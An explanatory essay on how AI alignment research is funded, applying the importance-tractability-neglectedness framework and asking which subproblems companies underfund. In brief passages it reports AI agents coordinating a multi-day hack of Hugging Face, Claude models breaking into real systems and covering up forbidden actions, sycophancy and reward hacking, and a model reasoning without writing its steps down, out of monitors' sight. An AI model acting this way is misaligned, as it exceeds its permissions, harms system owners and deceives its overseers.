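# Funding neglected problems in AI alignment research

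## Who pays for alignment research and how

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including those too capable for people to check directly, pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it more briefly as "making sure AI acts as intended".

This is hard because developers train these systems on examples instead of writing rules for how a chatbot should answer. They set up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the output scores well on the examples. A network can score well for reasons its developers never had in mind, and then behave badly on something the examples did not cover. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI who now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI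 Foundation, describes the bad outcome in *Resilience in the age of AI* as models deceiving people or pursuing goals beyond their design.

### Three subproblems

Alignment breaks into subproblems, meaning parts that people can state and work on separately. Three examples show how different the work can be.

Developers train most chatbots using human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such marks to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The method's weakness is that it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. If the answer is a long proof or ten thousand lines of code, a rater may well prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to help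 raters judge work they could not have done themselves.

Interpretability means working out what a network computes. Anyone who has the network can look up its numbers, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program. Researchers record the network's activity on different inputs and look for patterns that go with a concept, such as a language or a false statement. Then they strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. One hope is to catch a system that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons.

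The safety of many interacting agents is another distinct problem. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Agents that behave acceptably alone can still do harm together by passing on one another's mistakes or coordinating on something their operators never wanted. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the field's largest philanthropic funder, mentions that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the agents come from several companies, no single developer can test the combination.

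AI companies, philanthropic funders, governments, and investors in safety startups pay for alignment research. Funders rarely count alignment separately. Most of the sums below are for "AI safety", which also covers preventing misuse, testing, security and sometimes policy, so those sums are upper bounds on alignment funding.

### AI companies

The companies that build the largest models employ many alignment researchers, and they own the models and computers that much of the research needs. Outsiders mostly have to guess from indirect signs how much these companies spend on alignment research.

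Publications are one such sign. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic. This is weak evidence about budgets because a post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers are not the same unit, a caveat included in the analysis. Anthropic's share could also have fallen because its product teams began to post more.

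The columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated headcounts at AI companies and concluded, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

Researchers can also receive far less than their company announces. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. The team got around 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account to Fortune (2024). This was one team at one company, but it is a reason to distinguish pledges from spending.

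Companies also fund outside research, usually in smaller amounts. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a pooled grant programme that the UK government runs. In September 2026, Mercor, which supplies expert labour for training AI, committed $5 million to safety research at universities, nonprofits and small companies in the US and UK.

### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the groups and events that bring them into the field). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for that year.

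These figures are commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient Giving mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. So even if Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, researchers will not spend it all that year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best single source on the other funders. Manifund, which also makes grants, updates the list regularly, but many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The table's figures for Coefficient come from Coefficient, and the rest come from Manifund.

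| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Estimate by Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | Its own ceiling, for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A plan in a job posting |
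| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations it has published |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet founded | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | about $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate by Manifund |
| Four smaller funders together | $7M | $33M | Mixed |

The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself.

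The columns add up to roughly $0.5 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total surely overstates new money for research, because it mixes targets with commitments and counts some dollars more than once. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Even if the 2026 total were cut heavily, the increase would be large.

The money also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of rows in the table suggests. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round at Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies the other $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing round and is also a lead funder of Lightcone Commons. Researchers working on a subproblem that Coefficient's staff do not rate highly therefore have few other places to seek funding.

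The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest row to judge. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that it was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only model safety overlaps much with alignment, and the Foundation's aims there include independent testing and industry standards as well as foundational research. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $130 million is for alignment, or how accurate Manifund's $250 million guess is. Over the longer run the Foundation expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences combined. Four percent of that, or $1 billion, would match everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

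### Governments

The British government is the most visible public funder. Its AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI systems before release, does its own research, and has put more than £15 million into grants. The Alignment Project, which the Institute runs with outside backers, totals over £27 million. In October 2026 the government allocated the Institute £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Some of that money will go to alignment, though probably not the largest share.

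In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays for university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its current cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

### Investors

Some safety organisations are companies, and investors buy shares in them. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, makes investments of "up to $5M, and sometimes much more" alongside its grants. The 30 organisations and companies it has helped launch have raised $500 million in follow-on funding, though that total covers all three fields. Macroscopic also invests for profit.

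Coefficient has also begun to invest in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

Manifund gives no total for venture money in AI safety, and a total would be hard to interpret. A startup has to sell something, so investors' money tends to go to the parts of safety with paying customers.

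### The instruments

Funders have several ways to spend this money, and the differences matter here mainly because they settle who picks the problem.

- An open grant goes to a good proposal within a broad remit, and the applicant picks the problem. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, takes about five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Competition can be stiff: in 2026 a new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications.
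- A targeted call is a funder's invitation for proposals on problems that it has named. Schmidt Sciences ran three in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety. The multi-agent call, which it shared with Google DeepMind and other funders, offered up to $10 million in all and up to $1 million per award.
- Funding a new institute means paying for a team and its overheads for some years and leaving its leaders to choose most of the projects. Coefficient approved $160 million for a new alignment organisation, Resolution. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.
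- A fellowship pays a person rather than a project. Schmidt Sciences is offering up to three places for 2027 at $160,000 each, with alignment and interpretability among the priority topics.
- A prize pays for a result. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever solves a stated problem, and a retroactive prize rewards valuable work after someone has done it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced an inducement prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, had announced $75,000 in retroactive prizes by the end of September 2026.
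- A benchmark is a public task with fixed data and a scoring rule, on which researchers can compare methods. The funder pays someone to build the task and hopes that others will work on it at their own expense. Part of Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI will expand its benchmarking.
- Free computing gives researchers time on expensive chips in place of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The dollar figure depends on how one prices the chips.

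The largest grants often involve no public competition. Coefficient and Macroscopic both find most of their grantees through their own research. The funder then chooses an organisation, whose existing interests largely determine which subproblems get funded.

### From the total to its parts

If Coefficient's projection holds, its yearly commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. With funding growing that fast, it is more useful to ask which parts of alignment research get funded than whether the field does. Everything in alignment may still be short of money, since the field is tiny beside the spending on more powerful systems, as Olson pointed out. But that does not help a funder with another million dollars decide between interpretability and multi-agent safety.

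None of the published totals divides the money by subproblem. The joint call on multi-agent safety offered at most $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Other grants also support multi-agent safety, so these figures don't show its real share of the funding. Coefficient expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, so its staff are in effect already choosing among subproblems.

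## What it means for a research problem to be neglected

A research problem is neglected if it gets so little work, now and in the foreseeable future, that an extra dollar there does more good than in better-funded areas. A problem can therefore be neglected even if good people already work on it. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, a list of AI safety projects the funder would like to support, likewise notes that a place on the list "doesn't mean no one is working on that problem", only that Coefficient wants to fund more work on it.

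A neglected problem is easy to confuse with one that is small, unpopular, unsolved or rarely published on. If solving a problem would do little good, its low funding may be about right. An unpopular problem may have all the money it can use, but Lizka points out in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a critique of quick calculations about where to give, that a much-discussed problem may get little investment. Cancer is unsolved, but few people would call it short of money. A shortage of papers shows that few people publish on a problem, which is weak evidence about how many people work on it.

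### Importance, tractability and uncrowdedness

Philanthropists often estimate the value of the next dollar with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, or ITN. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours then published a version with exact definitions, which the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out in late 2014:

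- Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

When one multiplies the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

The third factor depends only on current spending. An extra $40,000 is a 1% increase for an area that gets $4 million a year, and a 0.02% increase for one that gets $200 million. Karnofsky called this factor "uncrowdedness", which is less confusing than "neglectedness" because an uncrowded area is neglected only if it is also important and tractable enough.

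Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, since it means predicting research that nobody has done yet. It may also vary the least. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) starts from a typical problem, where doubling the resources solves an expected 10% of what is left. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress, and few solvable problems are that hard. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable as the typical one, but such problems are also rare. So differences in importance and in existing spending usually matter more to the ranking. The argument assumes that each doubling achieves about as much as the last.

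### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Suppose the value of work in an area grows with the natural logarithm of yearly spending, so that raising spending from $4 million to $8 million adds as much value as raising it from $8 million to $16 million. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Coefficient Giving has treated returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default". The assumption makes most sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If solving it could take anything from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of total spending has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it.

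The value of the next dollar is then importance divided by spending, provided that the areas are equally tractable.

| Area | Importance | Yearly spending | Value per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $200 million | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| B | 2 | $4 million | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| B, after a company adds $40 million | 2 | $44 million | 2/44 = about 0.045 |

If area A is five times as important as area B but gets fifty times the money, the next dollar might do ten times as much good in B. If a company then decides to spend $40 million on B, the next dollar might do slightly more good in A, even though the problem itself hasn't changed. Judging whether a problem is neglected therefore partly requires forecasting what other people will spend.

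The forecast can be rough, though. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will come in, the expected value of the next million in B is about 0.27, more than five times its value in A. The funder would have to be 99% sure that the company will come in before A became the better choice.

Early money can also bring a solution sooner. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that other funders will eventually solve anyway. Each extra dollar then brings the solution forward by one year divided by the number of dollars the field spends in the year it succeeds. If the field is spending $4 million a year when it succeeds, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by about three months. If it is spending $44 million, the gain is about eight days. The extra money also frees some of the other funders'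 money for other uses, though Cotton-Barratt expects that to change the estimate by less than a factor of two in most cases worth funding.

Cotton-Barratt also applies the model to nuclear fusion. He roughly guesses that the field spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today. Dividing the yearly benefit by yearly spending gives 200. Multiplying that by the chance of success and dividing by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, gives about $22 of benefit per extra dollar. If the guesses are anywhere near right, a field with billions of dollars a year in funding could still be neglected, depending on what else the money could buy.

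### Hard cases

According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, but very few institutes work on preventing the causes of ageing. Spending is low partly because many scientists believe the problem is extremely hard.

It matters a great deal whether the experts mean "very hard" or "impossible". In the fusion calculation, raising the spending needed from 100 times today's total to 10,000 times only halves the answer, from $22 to $11. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 0.5% lowers it from $22 to 22 cents, and the research no longer pays for itself. The experts might also mean that nobody has a plan, which the mathematician Richard Hamming gave as the reason Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or time travel. A reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x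 tractability range* says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, sees no promising angle of attack on the core problem of alignment. If nobody has a plan, a large research programme would be premature, but a small grant to look for one could be worth a lot, because other funders could also use the result to decide whether to follow.

Some neglected problems need a critical mass of work, because starting in an empty field costs money before it produces anything. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, lists some of the obstacles: there is no earlier work to build on, every employee is a beginner, and potential supporters have never heard of the problem. The return on each additional dollar therefore rises at first and falls only later, a pattern the philosopher Will MacAskill has described as an S-curve.

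Suppose an area gets $4 million a year and produces nothing useful until spending reaches $10 million, after which its value is 2 × ln(spending / $10 million). A $1 million grant achieves nothing, but a $10 million grant takes spending to $14 million and produces 0.67 units of value, compared with 0.49 for the same grant to area A. So the area is neglected for a funder with $10 million but a poor choice for one with $1 million, unless several small funders can coordinate. A targeted call that funds ten teams at once, like the $10 million call on multi-agent safety, could cross such a threshold where ten isolated grants would not.

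In practice nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, which mentions open questions in AI alignment as a possible case, warns that treating the threshold as known makes marginal effort look more valuable than it is. The more uncertain the threshold, the smaller the chance that any particular grant is the one that crosses it.

A problem can look more neglected than it is when companies study it but do not publish their work. If companies privately spend $40 million a year on area B, an outsider who sees only the other $4 million overestimates the value of the next dollar about elevenfold. Lizka calls ignorance of unfamiliar sources of investment the "insider's curse". A funder who mostly talks to academics and nonprofits could easily make this mistake.

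Counting all the private work at full value would probably be a mistake too, because outsiders cannot check it or build on it. If a private dollar is worth a quarter of a public one, area B effectively has $14 million and the next million is worth about 0.14, nearly three times its value in area A. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort on a problem, then lowers the tractability score to account for such indirect work. Either method works if applied consistently. The right weight for private work depends on who needs the result. If only the company that already has the answer can use it, a public grant to rediscover it buys very little.

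Today's spending is a bad guide to how neglected a problem is if the problem will become easy later. Lizka gives the example of problems that people will automate as soon as they can, which will get a lot of work in the future. The funder is then choosing between research now and research in a year. For a sole funder, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the chance that an extra dollar produces the answer this year by the benefit of having it a year sooner, and compares the result with the return on keeping the dollar. With a 3% return and fairly ordinary assumptions about difficulty, it is worth spending until the total spent reaches about twice the benefit of one year's use of the answer.

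Cotton-Barratt notes that the return on waiting should include changes in the cost of research. If better AI tools halved that cost within a year, a saved dollar would buy twice as much, so the return on waiting would be about 100%. The worthwhile total would then fall to roughly a thirtieth of what it was, and most of the work should wait. The exception, which could be a large one in alignment, is problems whose answers people need before the tools arrive. For these, the benefit of having the answer a year sooner can outweigh even a 100% return on waiting.

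### Criticisms of the framework

The most common criticism is that the framework assumes diminishing returns. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* contrasts charities with competing firms. A firm whose costs fall as it grows will expand and undercut its rivals until further growth no longer helps. A charity or research field in the same position may never convince donors to fund its expansion, so it can stay at a size where more money would bring rising returns.

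Donny Feng, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses solar power as an example of a well-funded area that still deserves more funding. Renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Each investment in grids and storage also makes the others more useful. The comparison with alignment is loose, since most of that money pays for building and installing known technology rather than for research. But shared research tools could similarly make other alignment work more useful, on a small scale.

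Defenders of the framework mostly concede the point about the shape of returns. The three factors, as Cotton-Barratt defines them, multiply to the right answer whatever that shape is. The mistake is to treat low spending as a proxy for high value. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing the third factor with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of more work and allows for constant or rising returns. For research on problems of unknown difficulty, logarithmic returns are still a reasonable starting guess. A funder who knows something about a problem's structure, such as that it has a threshold, should use that instead.

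Another criticism is that the factors are not independent. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling the project's funding pays for 1% of the drug if the project has $10 million, but 10% if it has $100 million, so the project looks ten times more tractable only because it has more money. It is also ten times more crowded, so the two changes cancel. Multiplying the factors therefore works only if the evaluator re-estimates tractability at each level of funding. An evaluator who gives both versions the same tractability score will wrongly prefer the one with less funding.

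Lizka describes how the same shortcut lets people inflate a favourite area. They can take a modest problem and add to its definition some huge, untouched problems that nobody can do much about. Importance rises a thousandfold and spending barely changes. If one also assumes that tractability can fall by at most a hundredfold, the area now looks ten times better, although the money would go to the same work as before. A milder version is to measure importance broadly and spending narrowly. In multi-agent safety, this would mean counting every harm that interacting AI systems could ever cause, but only the grants with "multi-agent" in the title. Lizka's remedy is to define the problem by the kind of work that one would pay for, and to use that definition for all three factors. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects to exact definitions because once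 the factors multiply exactly to expected value, they stop being a quick rule of thumb, and the definitions probably no longer describe how people use them.

For a funder choosing among alignment subproblems, the most serious objection to favouring neglected ones is that low spending may be evidence of low promise. If all funders were well informed and wanted the same things, they would move money towards the best opportunities until the next dollar did equal good in every funded area. The areas with no money would be the ones that did not deserve any, and choosing the least-funded area would be worse than choosing at random. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses this extreme case to support a more modest claim, that low spending is weaker evidence in an area's favour when other funders know more and have values closer to one's own.

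In the worked example, area B would lose its lead over A only if the other funders knew something showing that B's true importance is 0.2 rather than 2. That is a big correction, but it isn't absurd for an area that many experts have examined and rejected. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety projects for the think tank Rethink Priorities, set technical research aside partly because many grantmakers already look for neglected directions there. But most of the philanthropic money in alignment comes from a few sources, so an area may be empty because one team rejected it, not because a dozen did so independently.

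The usual reply is to look for areas that are short of money for reasons unrelated to their promise, and differing values are the clearest of these. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that someone who cares about a result K times as much as society does should expect about K times the return from funding it, all else equal. Other people keep investing until another dollar would buy the same value, by their own standards, in every area they fund. Someone who cares ten times as much as they do about animal suffering, but values the other areas equally, would therefore get ten times as much value from another dollar spent on reducing it as from another dollar spent elsewhere. The argument applies only to projects that others are almost willing to fund, since a project that nobody considers may simply be bad. In alignment, it favours subproblems where the harm would fall mainly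 on people outside the companies.

These estimates are too crude to settle close comparisons. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when the estimated gap is a hundredfold or more. By that standard, area B's tenfold lead over area A is too small to be confident in. Lizka trusts the method most for narrow, similar problems that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. Alignment subproblems are similar to one another, but solving them is much harder to picture. Lizka suggests sketching what extra money would accomplish in each area, which for a choice as close as A and B probably means reading some proposals first.

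## Why companies leave some alignment problems alone

A funder who wants areas that are short of money for reasons unrelated to their promise could start with research that companies gain little from. The argument for looking there has four steps:

1. Companies fund research in proportion to the share of its value that they can keep.
2. Rivals and the public receive much of the value of some alignment results.
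3. Companies therefore spend too little on those results.
4. An outside funder can tell which results they are.

The economics behind this is old and fairly well supported. It is hard to apply to a particular alignment subproblem, because outsiders can't see what companies study in private and are bad at guessing which research will later improve a product.

### What a company can keep

Economists worked out the general argument around 1960. Research produces information, which is expensive to find but cheap to copy. A company can patent a method, but it can't charge everyone who learns from the method and invents a different one. Employees also take what they know to their next job. Selling the information directly is hard too, since a buyer can't judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is in further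 research, well before any product. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) makes the same point about applied research, where other firms can "free-ride" on a discovery.

A result's appropriability is the share of its value that the company keeps. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that returns are logarithmic and the next dollar spent on a problem is worth $100 million divided by total spending. A company that keeps all the value will spend $100 million, where the next dollar brings back $1. A company that keeps 5% will stop at $5 million, where another dollar would still create $20 of value but bring the company only $1. When returns are logarithmic, spending is proportional to appropriability.

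Having more companies doesn't necessarily increase spending. If five companies each keep 5% of the value of some research and all of them can read the results, each wants $5 million spent on it, no matter who pays. Once one company has spent that much, the others have no reason to add to it, even though the five together would gain from spending $25 million.

The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews some serious theoretical objections to public research subsidies but finds that the evidence still supports the presumption that markets underfund research. One familiar objection in economics is that companies racing for the same invention can together spend more on it than it is worth. AI companies are racing mostly towards more capable systems, so this objection applies best to safety research that also improves a product.

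### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is the clearest example of such research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as safety work, to teach systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2017 they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two clips looked better. By early 2022 OpenAI was training language models in much the same way. Its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November, and the method became standard across the industry.

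In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. They mention that OpenAI's main paper on the method has 13,000 citations.

OpenAI published the method and its rivals copied it, so OpenAI did not keep most of the value. Companies invested in the method because of its capability co-benefit, the gain in a product's usefulness that comes as a by-product of safety research. Each company that adopted the method got a chatbot that people would rather use, so it was willing to pay for its own raters and engineers.

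Companies have less incentive to fix the method's flaws. A chatbot that learns to please raters may also learn sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and users may not appreciate a company removing it. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted six from companies.

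The history also suggests that it is hard to predict which problems will stay neglected. In 2017, teaching a simulated robot to do backflips must have looked a long way from any product, and a funder could reasonably have called the work neglected. About five years later, companies were paying for it themselves. An early grant might have sped up the method's development, but companies would have done most of the later work anyway.

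### Reasons not to pay

A company may have several reasons to leave a problem alone, and outside money helps with some more than others.

The simplest reason companies leave some alignment problems alone is that they would capture little of the benefit from solving them. A reliable test for deception that worked on any company's model would be valuable to everyone, but customers might never notice it. Outside funding suits this kind of work well because the result would be public whoever paid for it.

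A company may also expect to keep the value of a project but have to wait too long for it. If a company wants a 20% yearly return, $100 million arriving in ten years is worth about $16 million today, compared with about $76 million if it arrives in 18 months. A funder that accepts a 3% return would value the ten-year payoff at about $74 million, so a project can be worthwhile for a philanthropist but not for a company just because the philanthropist is more patient. This advantage shrinks if people need the research results soon, because then a patient funder can't wait ten years either.

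Some results might embarrass a company or invite regulation. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to thoroughly research or publicise problems that could hurt their sales or their standing with regulators. Detailed logs of how people use a chatbot could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and would help anyone suing the company.

This seems to explain why companies keep quiet about problems better than why they don't study them. A company usually wants to know what is wrong with its product, even if it would rather nobody else did. Recent disclosures are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a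 narrow task. However, Anthropic would have had difficulty concealing the incidents, since they reached other people's computers and the UK's AI Security Institute reported one of them itself.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is somewhat stronger evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. Still, this is one review at one company, and outsiders would probably never hear of a vetoed review.

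Some neglected problems involve more than one company. If two companies' agents cause harm together, each company can blame the other, and a company that fixes its own agent gains little while the other agent still fails. Similarly, when a developer builds an app on a model rented from an AI company, responsibility for safety passes to the developer. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well such developers use safeguards.

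Companies have reason to leave only part of multi-agent safety alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI has good reason to study how its own agents behave together. Research on mixtures of agents from different companies is harder to fund. A funder who assumes that companies ignore all of multi-agent safety will probably pay for some work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

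### What company papers leave out

Strauss and colleagues provide the best data on which subjects companies avoid. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most came from a public research database, but the team also took papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly using a collection by Delaney, Guest and Williams. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and sort them into eight categories.

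Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability accounted for 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. This is evidence against the claim that companies neglect safety research in general.

The pattern is different for risks that appear once people are using the systems. The team searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight such risk areas.

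| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Behavioural | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 28% |
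| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 94% |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 | |

The eight areas make up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. That gap is too small to support Strauss and colleagues' claim that companies "severely neglect" these areas, unless universities do too.

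The accuracy row is more informative. It covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. The other areas together account for roughly 3% of company papers and 5.4% of university papers. Companies publish more where a fix would improve the product and less elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect from the economic argument.

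Commercial incentives can't explain why universities also publish so little on these risks. Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that researchers outside the companies lack data, because only the companies have records of how people use their systems. The other is the influence of people worried about existential risk, who tend to see the model itself as the source of danger. Both are plausible, but the study does not test them against each other.

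Keyword counts are also a rough measure. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so most of the rest presumably apply AI to finance or medicine without studying its dangers. The study excludes system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model, and it can't include unpublished work. Published work may be a shrinking part of the total, since the team found signs of a broad fall in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

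The numbers are also getting old, as at least one company has since moved into areas that looked empty in early 2025. The page for Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team now lists research on how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, along with data for outside researchers. In March 2026 the company published a study of what nearly 81,000 users said they want from AI and fear it might do.

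Few of the areas in the table are alignment problems. Company safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, so Strauss and colleagues' results can't show that companies neglect alignment as a whole. They better indicate which kinds of safety work companies prefer.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can understand and describing how the parts work together. A company that funded only research with an early or private benefit would probably not have started this project. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Commercial pressure is only one possible reason for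 this apparent move away from long-term research.

Companies probably leave some alignment problems alone partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the newer methods, and a company whose models have attacked real systems needs to be able to explain why. But some companies still fund work on the older goal of understanding how networks work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability startup Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the outlook for this goal is much better than researchers had feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

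Lindsey's own reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The more a model thinks without writing, the more developers need tools that inspect its internal activity. Claude and other systems have also attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

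Difficulty is also part of the reason companies left some problems alone. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while translating its internal activity into text is going well.

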